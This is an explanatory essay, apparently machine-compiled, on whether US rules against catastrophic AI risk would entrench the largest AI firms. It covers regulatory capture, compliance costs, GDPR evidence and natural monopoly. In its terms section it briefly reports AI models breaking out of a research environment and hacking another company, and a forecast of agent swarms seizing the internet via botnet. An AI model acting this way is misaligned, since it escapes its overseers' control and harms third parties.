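# Does Guarding Against AI Catastrophe Entrench the Largest AI Companies? The Argument in US Policy

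## What is the dispute about?

The most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models can write software, find security holes in it and help with problems in biology. In a long-running argument in US politics, one side fears that such a model will cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by acting on its own, and wants binding rules to prevent it. The other side fears that the rules will leave the technology under the control of the few firms that can afford to comply.

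Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known voice for the first fear. David Sacks, a venture investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, is among the loudest for the second. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, quotes Sacks as saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". Many people hold both fears. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, then asked readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

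### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before building it, so lawmakers often go by the amount of computation used to train it instead. *California SB 53* (2025) counts a model as frontier if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) calculations, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A legal cutoff of this kind is called a *compute threshold*.

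An *incumbent* is a company that already leads the market for frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A *challenger* is a company or open project trying to catch up with the incumbents or displace them. A company can move from one category to the other. Anthropic was once a small firm, as Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, points out in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026).

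A *barrier to entry* is a cost or legal obstacle that a new firm must overcome to compete. Miller's example is a set of compliance rules that Anthropic has the staff to follow and a ten-person start-up does not. The price of computer chips is also a barrier, though not one created by legislation. *Entrenchment* is a lasting increase in incumbents' protection from competition, whether or not anyone intended it. A licensing law would cause entrenchment if it kept the same three labs in front for ten years because newcomers could not get licenses, even if its drafters had thought only about bioweapons.

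*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulated industry steers a rule or a regulator for its own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who held that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry". The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives a standard example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that once decided which airlines could fly which routes. In 40 years it never approved a new major long-distance airline. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as an industry co-opting regulation to put private welfare ahead of public welfare. Under that definition, an industry that persuades its regulator to do nothing has also captured it.

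*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or the failure of critical infrastructure, such as a terrorist releasing an engineered virus or a hacking campaign shutting down a power grid. California law sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *Uplift* is the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from an AI model over other available tools. A would-be poisoner gains no uplift from a model that repeats a library textbook, but gains a good deal from one that can diagnose why the last batch of poison failed. California's SB 53 includes a version of this idea by excluding risks from information that people can already get elsewhere in much the same form.

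A *demonstrated risk* is one whose key steps people have observed in tests or real incidents. A *speculative risk* rests mainly on argument or forecast, and its key steps have not yet been observed. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, so the risk that AI agents may attack a target nobody gave them is demonstrated. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That risk is speculative even if it could arrive soon, because it rests mainly on a forecast.

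An *open-weight model* is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A hospital can run one on its own servers without asking the developer, but a criminal can do the same. The developer cannot recall a copy once someone has downloaded it.

The remaining terms describe kinds of law. A *transparency rule*, such as SB 53, requires AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents, but they don't need permission to release a model. *Pre-release approval* lets the government stop a model from being released. Amodei proposed this in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's control over new airplanes. An *antitrust exemption* lets competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. Felstead (2026) pointed out that rival labs might need one before they could agree to pause development together.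 AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for an exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported one attempt to write it into law. *Preemption* means that federal law overrides state law. For example, Congress could set a single national standard for frontier models and override California's.

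### Cost, motive and monopoly

In Kahn's summary, Sacks accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily obey, thereby eliminating start-ups and open-source models as competitors. This accusation combines three claims, any one of which can be true while the other two are false. The cost claim is that safety rules burden small firms more than large ones. The motive claim is that incumbents seek the rules for that reason. The monopoly claim is that a single firm would end up with the market.

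The cost claim is largely arithmetic, because the same fee takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an outside audit costs $5 million. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a figure Kahn cites, and the audit would take less than a hundredth of one percent of that. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend half of it on the audit. Staff matter too. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that a certification process requires, and that start-ups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb".

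Unequal compliance costs don't have to lead to monopoly, though. Kahn draws a comparison with restaurants. Large chains probably find food-safety and labor rules easier to follow than a family business does, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. A city's kitchen inspections can also be explained without a plot by the chains. The comparison is loose, because training a frontier model takes far more capital than opening a restaurant, but it does show that unequal costs alone are not enough to establish that monopoly will follow.

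The motive claim could be true even if the rules had no effect on the market. An incumbent might lobby for a rule to hurt its rivals, and legislators might then exempt every small developer. (Amodei says that many of the rules Anthropic has favored contain such exemptions, based on revenue or spending on training.) A company's self-interest may also have nothing to do with challengers. In September 2026, Sacks suggested that Anthropic had a different motive, the "massive product-liability exposure" it would face if its products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack (Garekar 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). And companies that seek influence often want fewer rules. In 17 interviews with experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, the main worry was capture that would leave AI with weak regulation, lopsided regulation or none.

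An advocate who sincerely fears a catastrophe can still ask for a rule that happens to entrench their own company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts much of Amodei's case for regulation but objects to letting the industry police itself, partly because Anthropic is currently winning the race it proposes to slow.

Finally, a monopoly could form without safety rules or scheming. Amodei himself says that AI tends to concentrate economic power because training and running powerful models takes so much computing, though he adds that this is very different from a world with only one or a few companies. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the United States never used regulation to address the problems in the markets that Big Tech runs, and that those markets became concentrated as a result. Most critics don't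 need to claim that there will be a monopoly, because three well-protected incumbents would also count as entrenchment.

Evidence that would settle one claim leaves the others open. Figures on compliance spending can test the claim about cost, but not the claim about motive. An internal memo showing that a company backed a rule to hold back competitors would not prove that the rule did so. The remedies also differ. If the problem is the cost of compliance, legislators can exempt small firms. If the problem is motive, they can keep the companies out of the drafting. If the market would concentrate even without the safety rule, dropping the rule will not prevent concentration.

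### What "speculative" can mean

Opponents of safety rules often call the dangers speculative. The word can mean improbable, distant in time or unproven, and a risk can be any one of these without the others. A large asteroid strike is improbable in any given year, but one could come next year, and we know from craters that such strikes happen. Few dispute that the sun will swell and scorch the Earth, but that is billions of years away. Amodei's botnet forecast is unproven, but if it is right, the danger is near. Nobody has a reliable way to measure how probable it is.

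Whether to act on a risk depends on the size of the harm as well as its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a million people die means an average of 1,000 deaths a year. If the harm is far off, lawmakers have a reason to wait, provided they can move quickly later. If the risk is unproven, they have a reason to collect evidence, which is roughly why Amodei says he backed only transparency rules at first. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that AI might one day help to produce biological weapons, but not exactly what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could easily have missed the most important ones. Brookings similarly describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for future regulation.

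By June 2026 Amodei was writing that the risks "are clearly here", but his essay treats only the cyber risk as already demonstrated, by Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview model. He writes that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI systems acting autonomously "may not be far behind".

His opponents do not all mean the same thing either. Trump said of robots taking over the world, "That's not going to happen", which is a judgment about how likely it is. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the risk of AI turning on humanity "theoretical", which is closer to saying that the risk is unproven. New test results could answer the think tank's objection without disproving Trump's prediction.

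### Who the parties are

- Incumbent labs fear a catastrophe from their own or a rival's models, and they fear losing ground if they slow down alone. OpenAI's position in June 2026, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported it, was that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules.
- Venture investors and start-ups fear compliance costs and long waits for approval. Sacks complained in October 2025 of a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, in a post that Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported.
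- Open-weight developers fear that a government power to block releases would amount to a ban on their models.
- Antitrust reformers fear concentrated private power, with or without safety rules. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".
- Safety advocates fear that a mass-casualty attack or a loss of control will come before any binding rule does. They include Encode and the Secure AI Project, two of the three groups that the California Legislature lists as the source of SB 53.
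- Federal officials are divided. Trump fears losing the AI race to China, while Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that want safety rules and an antitrust exemption together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.
- State officials fear that Congress will leave frontier AI without any rules. California's legislators also wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

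### Turning points, 2023 to December 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter urging a pause in giant AI experiments.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a bill on frontier-model safety.
- January 2025: Trump revokes the Biden administration's order on AI oversight.
- September 29, 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- June 2026: Trump signs an order that makes government review of new models voluntary, and the White House restricts two Anthropic models for about two weeks.
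- July 28, 2026: More than 1,200 employees of leading labs ask the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.
- September 12, 2026: Amodei calls for the industry to slow down, and Trump rejects the idea within days.
- October 2026: The Trump administration dismisses the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", in Law360's report.

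## How can a safety rule protect the largest firms, and has it done so in other industries?

A safety rule can favor large firms even if it doesn't mention size and no one lobbied for it. The simplest way is through a compliance cost that is the same for companies of every size.

### Fixed costs

Suppose every developer of a certain kind of model had to spend $5 million a year on the audit imagined earlier, including paperwork and security staff. For a company of Anthropic's size, with $65 billion in revenue, that would be under 0.01% of revenue. It would be 1% for a company with $500 million in revenue and 10% for one with $50 million. If the smallest company would otherwise have kept a tenth of its revenue as profit, the audit would use up its entire profit.

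Measuring the cost against revenue can exaggerate the problem, though, because young AI companies live on investors' money. One that has raised $1 billion can pay $5 million a year for a long time. Entry depends on whether investors still expect to make a profit. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) models this decision for mobile apps, and the model applies to other products too. A developer builds an app if its expected revenue exceeds the development cost, C0. A new rule raises that cost to C1 and cuts expected revenue by an amount Δ. The developer then builds only apps that would have been expected to earn more than C1 + Δ under the old rules, so those expected to earn between C0 and C1 + Δ no longer get built. Because developers can't predict which apps will succeed, some of the missing ones would have been hits. An app already on the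 market needs only enough revenue to cover the cost of complying, because its developer has already paid to build it.

Opponents of AI regulation sometimes go further and argue that compliance costs put start-ups out of business. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes this argument, summarizes it as the claim that start-ups must choose between obeying the rules and surviving as competitors. On the figures above, that could be true of a company with $50 million in revenue and little funding, but it is hard to believe of one with $500 million in revenue.

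A safety rule can favor large firms when compliance costs about the same regardless of a firm's size. Many safety duties work this way, because a small company's model takes about as much work to test as a large company's model of the same ability. A fee proportional to revenue or computing use, by contrast, would take the same share from large and small firms.

Rules that do good can still protect the largest firms as a side effect. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires proof that a new drug is safe and effective, and big established firms can pay for that proof far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to exit.

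### Raising rivals' costs

A rule that raises a company's costs can still increase its profits if it raises its rivals' costs more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a big firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. The predatory firm loses money from the first day, and faster than its smaller rivals do. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if none of them leaves the market, because higher costs lead them to cut their output. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard that shuts out rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

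Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors, each too small to affect the price. The dominant firm supplies whatever demand the fringe leaves over. When a rule raises the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), the small firms supply less and the price goes up. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. Holding its output fixed, the setup implies that

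price rise = ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ (εs × (1 − σ)))

Here ΔMC is the increase in the fringe's marginal cost, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises 1%, buyers cut their purchases by ε percent (the elasticity of demand) and the fringe increases its output by εs percent (the elasticity of supply).

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader has half the market, ε is 0.5 and εs is 1. The divisor is then 2, so a rule that adds $4 to the fringe's cost per unit raises the price by $2, and the leader profits if the rule costs it less than $2 per unit. If buyers are four times as sensitive to price, the price rises by only 80 cents, and the leader profits only if the rule costs it less than that per unit.

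The calculation holds only for costs that grow with each unit sold, such as the cost of monitoring customers' use of a model. A yearly audit costs the same however much a company sells, so it gives small firms no reason to cut output and helps the leader only if some of them leave the market or never enter it. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that earlier theory concentrated on variable costs, and they calculate the range of fixed costs over which the strategy is profitable.

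Salop and Scheffman also found that firms can gain from a cost that affects them all equally. This requires that barriers already keep newcomers out, marginal costs rise more than average costs, and buyers have few alternatives. Under those conditions, three incumbents could all benefit from a rule that is expensive for each of them.

### Why an industry asks for regulation

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry with political power seeks regulation rather than cash because a subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it, while control over entry keeps the benefit with existing firms. His example was the quota system for imported oil. By his figures, it cost Americans $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry equally well if refiners had not had to share it with every new refinery. He proposed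 that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

He cited an estimate that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which decides which new banks get insurance, had used this power to cut the rate of entry into commercial banking by 60%. He also pointed to trucking, where the number of federally licensed carriers fell for decades, although the freight they hauled grew immensely and more than 5,000 applications a year came in for new certificates.

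The truck weight limits he studied come closest to a safety rule. By the early 1930s every state limited the size and weight of trucks. The limits had a good public purpose, since heavy trucks damage roads, but railroads also had reason to want them because trucks were taking their short-haul business. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Comparing the 48 states, Stigler found looser limits on four-wheeled trucks where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where rail hauls were long enough that trucks posed little threat. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits, which reflected both the public interest and the railroads' interest.

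That is a more modest result than Stigler's claim that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation for their own benefit. An essay published in ProMarket fifty years later lists overclaiming first among five core weaknesses of Stigler's article. Peltzman also prefers a less absolute version of the claim. The label "regulatory capture" came later. Stigler never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

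Rules that protect an industry often come from a coalition that the economist Bruce Yandle called "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, and rarely from the industry asking for them openly. Both groups supported laws against selling liquor on Sundays. The Baptists objected to drinking and supplied the moral argument. The bootleggers sold liquor illegally and profited when the legal shops closed for the day. Politicians could back the laws by publicly siding with the Baptists.

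The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. The comparison is fair within limits, but it is not evidence for or against the advocates' claims. The Baptists were sincere, and drunkenness was a real problem. The theory is more useful for examining the details of a rule. Bootleggers cared about who sold the liquor on Sunday, not whether people drank less. An AI company acting as a bootlegger would push for provisions that burden rivals more than safety requires, and it would have little reason to support a law that exempts every small developer.

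AI companies have also lobbied against stricter rules. *Reverse Regulatory Capture*, a forum post, cites OpenAI as a counterexample because it lobbied the European Union to keep its GPT models out of the "high risk" category, which would have brought stringent legal requirements. A company seeking protection from competition would have welcomed those requirements if it expected them to hurt its rivals more.

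### Standards and expertise that come from the industry

Legislators can favor incumbents by copying what incumbents already do. Imagine that three leading labs each spend two months testing a new model, with a large specialist staff, and a legislator who wants a workable standard writes that practice into law. The three labs can comply at almost no extra cost. A challenger with a quicker method that works just as well must still add the two months and hire the staff. This has the same effect as Salop and Scheffman's nearly costless product standard, even if the incumbents never lobby for it.

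A law that specified the result and left the method open would avoid this, but only where someone can measure the result. Where nobody can, the people who write the technical standards have a lot of influence. The EU's AI Act relies heavily on companies' self-assessments and on compliance with such standards, according to *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026).

Regulators also depend on industry for knowledge, because a company knows more about its product than any inspector does. The inspector may have learned the trade at that company or hope to work there later. The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States, shows how badly an agency can fail when its staff get too close to the companies they regulate. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded, killing 11 workers and spilling nearly five million barrels of oil. *Regulatory Capture*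 (2026) reports that federal investigators found the agency had accepted meals, gifts and in some cases illegal payments from the companies, and had rubber-stamped inspection reports. The Obama administration abolished the agency and divided its work among three new ones.

The companies in that case got lax oversight, but nothing in the account suggests that they got protection from new drillers. Private auditors don't solve the problem, because companies can capture them too. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* cites 1986 work by the economist Jean Tirole for the point that a captured auditor makes oversight less effective.

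### Rules that hold back the leaders

A rule can also work against the largest firms. If the $5 million duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the company with $50 million pays nothing. If the rule also makes the leaders test each model for two months before release, the small company gets two months to catch up. Several AI laws contain similar exemptions for smaller developers.

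Politics often produces this result, because small firms have more influence over legislators than over the market. Stigler observed it in the oil import quotas. In 1959 the government let the smallest refineries import 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the share fell steadily with size to 3.8% for the largest. Imported oil was cheaper, so the quotas favored the smallest refineries while protecting the industry from outsiders.

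An exemption for smaller firms can discourage them from growing, because a company just under the revenue threshold faces a $5 million bill if it crosses it. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) reviews research suggesting that Europe, where economists have studied this effect most, has too many firms below an efficient size and too few in the middle. That matters for the AI debate because medium-sized challengers are the most likely to threaten an incumbent.

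Regulators can also put the duty on the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, model a developer that builds a general AI model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. If the law sets a badly designed minimum for the second company's safety spending, the first may cut its own and rely on the second to make up the difference, which can reduce total safety. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a very strict rule can drive the supplier of the underlying AI model out of the market, and that supplier may well be an incumbent. Subsidies would lower the cost of safety work.

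### Europe's privacy law

Some of the best measurements come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which authorities began to enforce on May 25, 2018. It concerns personal data, not catastrophes, but it put costly duties on digital companies of every size on a known date.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly scanned more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018 and recorded which vendors each site used for advertising, hosting, audience measurement and similar services. Their software made each scan look like a visit from France. Within a week of the GDPR deadline, the average number of vendors per site fell by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three quarters of that drop came within days of the deadline.

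Sites mostly kept the big vendors. Among sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and then dropped one, 98.9% kept Google's. Johnson and colleagues measured concentration across all vendors with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. It runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose from 146 to 171, a 17% increase, but both figures are far below 2,500, the threshold US regulators used for a "highly concentrated" market. The table gives the changes they found in the index for several kinds of vendor.

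| Type of vendor | One week after the deadline | 27 weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| All vendors | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | +3.8% | −3.6% |
| Privacy compliance | +4.9% | +56.5% |

By the end of the year, the overall effect had disappeared. The market may have recovered from a shock, or website owners may have noticed that nobody was enforcing the law, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The advertising figures fit the second explanation better. Regulators scrutinized advertising vendors most closely, and that part of the market remained more concentrated after 27 weeks. But the later numbers are weaker evidence than the early ones, because the law applied to so many websites that the economists had no clean control group, and other changes in a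 fast-moving industry had more time to affect the results. The economists also had no data on prices, so they can't say whether anyone paid more.

The study suggests that a rule can favor large vendors for reasons other than the vendors' own compliance costs. The websites were the customers, and they chose which vendors to keep. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a business may prefer a large vendor because its product is better or because it looks legally safer, so a small vendor could lose a sale even if it complied fully.

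Janßen and colleagues found much larger effects on mobile apps. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new arrivals fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that went on to pass 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so the law also kept out apps that many people would have installed. Using a model of demand and entry, the economists estimated that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

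The figure for disappearing apps is probably too high. Google was purging outdated and low-quality apps from its store around the same time. Apple's App Store, whose developers had to obey the same law, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters. A survey of 650 German developers, which doesn't depend on counting apps, also supports a smaller effect. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey included only developers who were still in business.

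Fewer apps also doesn't necessarily mean entrenchment, because small and large developers could have withdrawn apps in equal proportion. But the law's maximum fine can take a larger share of a small firm's revenue. The maximum is 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger, so a company with €50 million in revenue could be fined 40% of it.

### Compliance costs by firm size

If compliance were purely a fixed cost, the smallest firms would spend the largest share of their budgets on it. Trebbi and colleagues tested this for the United States with government survey data on about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each related to regulation, then used wage data to estimate the share of payroll each firm spent on such tasks. The average was between 1.34% and 3.33%, depending on how broadly they defined compliance work.

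The share of payroll spent on compliance was highest at firms with around 500 employees, where it was about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. By the same figures, the share was roughly a quarter higher at the largest firms than at the smallest.

The economists attribute the rise in compliance costs up to 500 employees to lighter rules for small firms. Above that size, fixed costs become the main factor. Large firms assign compliance work to specialists, and each additional employee adds less to the total cost. The economists found no sign that inspectors treated firms of different sizes differently enough to explain the pattern.

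These results count against the idea that regulation in general weighs most on the smallest companies. They fit better with the worry that it weighs most on challengers that have outgrown their exemptions but still lack an incumbent's compliance department. But the study leaves out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, which is hardest on new companies. It also averages over every kind of regulation, from tax paperwork to mine safety, so it can't show what one demanding safety law would do.

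### Airlines, banks and medicines

The Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new major airline, a record Stigler was already citing in 1971. This is the starkest example of a regulator keeping newcomers out, but the board was an economic regulator. An applicant had to persuade it that the public needed another airline on a route, and established airlines could argue that the public did not.

Congress ended that system in 1978 but kept the Federal Aviation Administration's safety rules. An airline still needed a safety certificate, but it no longer had to show that the market had room for it. New airlines soon began flying, although many later failed or merged with larger ones. The old system, rather than the safety rules, had kept newcomers out for four decades.

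Other safety rules have been harder on small firms. Trebbi and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Thomas, who found that FDA regulation had large negative effects on small pharmaceutical companies. They also cite List and co-authors, who found in 2003 that air-quality rules had strongly discouraged new factories in New York State during the 1980s. The FDA's rules may burden small firms more than airline certification does because a drug company has to run expensive trials for every new product, while a certified airline can add flights without repeating the certification process.

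A safety rule can also help newcomers by making customers willing to trust them. A buyer who can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one will stick to well-known companies. If a credible regulator guarantees a minimum level of safety, an unknown company has a better chance. With deposit insurance, for example, savings up to the insured limit are as safe in a small-town bank as in the largest bank in the country, so a cautious saver has no reason to prefer the large one. But Stigler accused the FDIC, which provides this insurance, of cutting bank entry by 60%. The guarantee helped small banks that were already open, but the agency's control over who could get it kept new ones from opening.

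For AI, the argument from trust still rests mainly on theory. Laufer and colleagues found in a theoretical model that well-designed rules can make AI safer and also benefit both the original developer and the company that adapts its AI. This happens when each company would gain from the other's spending on safety but can't count on it without a rule.

### How much of this applies to AI

Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and that few writers have taken the danger seriously. The paper, published in *AI & Society*, describes the harms and injustices that captured safety rules would probably cause and criticizes several proposals for preventing them. By capture, Metcalf means that organizations use their economic or political power to enrich themselves unjustly through regulation. A rule that entrenches incumbents by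 accident doesn't meet this definition, so neither the privacy studies nor the arithmetic of fixed costs can establish capture in this sense.

*Law Proofing the Future* draws on Metcalf for three features that make AI especially prone to regulatory capture: rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands. All three describe AI well, but it is less clear that they lead to rules that shut out competitors.

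Legislators struggle to keep up with rapid innovation, so they leave the details to agencies and standards bodies, where company experts contribute much of the discussion. Rapid innovation also makes a captured rule less valuable to the companies that shaped it, because a testing standard that suits the leading labs this year may fit their models badly next year and burden them too.

The knowledge gap is the most convincing of the three. A lab has worked with its new model for months before any official sees it. It could use that advantage to persuade a regulator that only its own expensive safety methods are good enough, which would hurt challengers. But a lab that wanted weak oversight, like that of offshore drilling before 2010, might instead persuade the regulator that the model is less dangerous than it seems.

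The largest AI companies have the concentrated resources to influence policy, and there is evidence that they try. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* lists 27 patterns of corporate capture and reports 249 cases of them in 100 articles published around the EU's negotiations over the AI Act and three international AI summits. The count shows that journalists and others often report industry influence, but it doesn't show that the influence changed a law or kept a competitor out. Opponents of safety rules, including the venture investors who finance challengers, also have plenty of money. Stigler expected this, since one of the limits he saw on any industry's power was that politics lets powerful outsiders into the discussion.

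Metcalf therefore has good reason to urge caution. The three features make it likely that companies will shape AI rules to serve their own interests, but predicting that those rules will be too strict rather than too weak requires further evidence.

The accidental forms of entrenchment carry over to AI more directly. Fixed costs and customers' caution work the same way in any industry. A hospital or bank that has to answer for the AI it uses may choose a famous supplier for the same reasons that websites kept Google. Once it has built its systems around that supplier, switching is expensive. Economists have long known that such switching costs give a company power over its existing customers, as *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* explains. The effect could therefore last longer in AI than it did for website vendors, which a site can replace by changing some code.

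The GDPR's effects are a poor guide to the size of an AI safety law's effects, because the GDPR applied to hobbyists with one app as well as to Google. A law about catastrophic risk can cover only the few companies that train frontier models, and those companies have large budgets. If a challenger spends $500 million on training a model, a safety duty that costs $5 million adds 1%, which is unlikely to decide whether anyone enters the market. A duty that costs $100 million, or one that legislators extend to everyone who adapts an existing model, could deter entry.

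The airline precedent applies only in part. A regulator who judges whether a model is safe has no reason to consider whether the country needs another AI company, and Congress could forbid the regulator from considering it. The regulator could still hold newcomers back by being slow. An airline could fly the same planes after waiting a year for permission, but competitors would have overtaken an AI company's model by then.

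## Would the AI market be concentrated even without safety rules?

Critics can fairly blame a safety rule only for the concentration it adds. Suppose a strict licensing law is in force in 2031 and only three companies train frontier models. The law eliminated three competitors if six would have survived without it, but none if the price of chips would have left only three anyway. An observer in 2031 would see the same three companies in either case. Economists could estimate the effect of Europe's privacy law because thousands of websites reacted to a single deadline, but there is no second frontier AI market for comparison. Any estimate of the damage therefore depends on a forecast of how the market would have developed without the rule.

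### The natural-monopoly argument

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. With C(Q) as the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, illustrate natural monopoly with a factory big enough to make all the world's ping-pong balls. If a second firm built another, the two would cut prices to the cost of making one more ball. Neither would earn back the cost of its factory, so few investors would fund the second one.

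The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has similar features. A lab pays a huge sum once to train a model, then answers each question cheaply, so its average cost falls as it gains customers. User data could also widen an early lead. The lab with the first popular product collects data before its competitors can and uses it to improve the model, which attracts more users. If this is right, the market could end up with one or a few companies even if Congress never passes a safety law.

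### The reply, premise by premise

Goldstein and Salib both have ties to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk. They want governments to regulate AI's dangers but doubt that monopoly is one of the main ones.

They argue that training costs should be judged relative to demand. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion, the cost of running ChatGPT at around $5 billion, and OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue at more than $13 billion. On these figures, one company could serve all of ChatGPT's users for $6 billion, while four companies that each trained a model and split the users would spend $9 billion in total. One company is still cheapest, so the textbook condition for a natural monopoly holds, but the expected revenue would cover the costs of all four unless competition pushed prices down too far.

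Anthropic's accounts suggest less room than that. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and had $16.286 billion in revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the compute spending went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In Goldstein and Salib's example, by contrast, a company spends five times as much on serving users as on training. Development costs don't shrink when a company has fewer customers. Even so, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

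Goldstein and Salib's most important argument is that competitors can follow the leader cheaply. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance halves every eight months. If the cost of laying railroad track had fallen that fast in the 19th century, they write, the railroads would not have been an especially harmful natural monopoly. They also rely on the scaling law, the pattern that a model's performance rises only slowly with the computation used to train it. If doubling performance takes a thousand times the computation, a challenger with a tenth of the leader's computation would get about 79% of the leader's performance.

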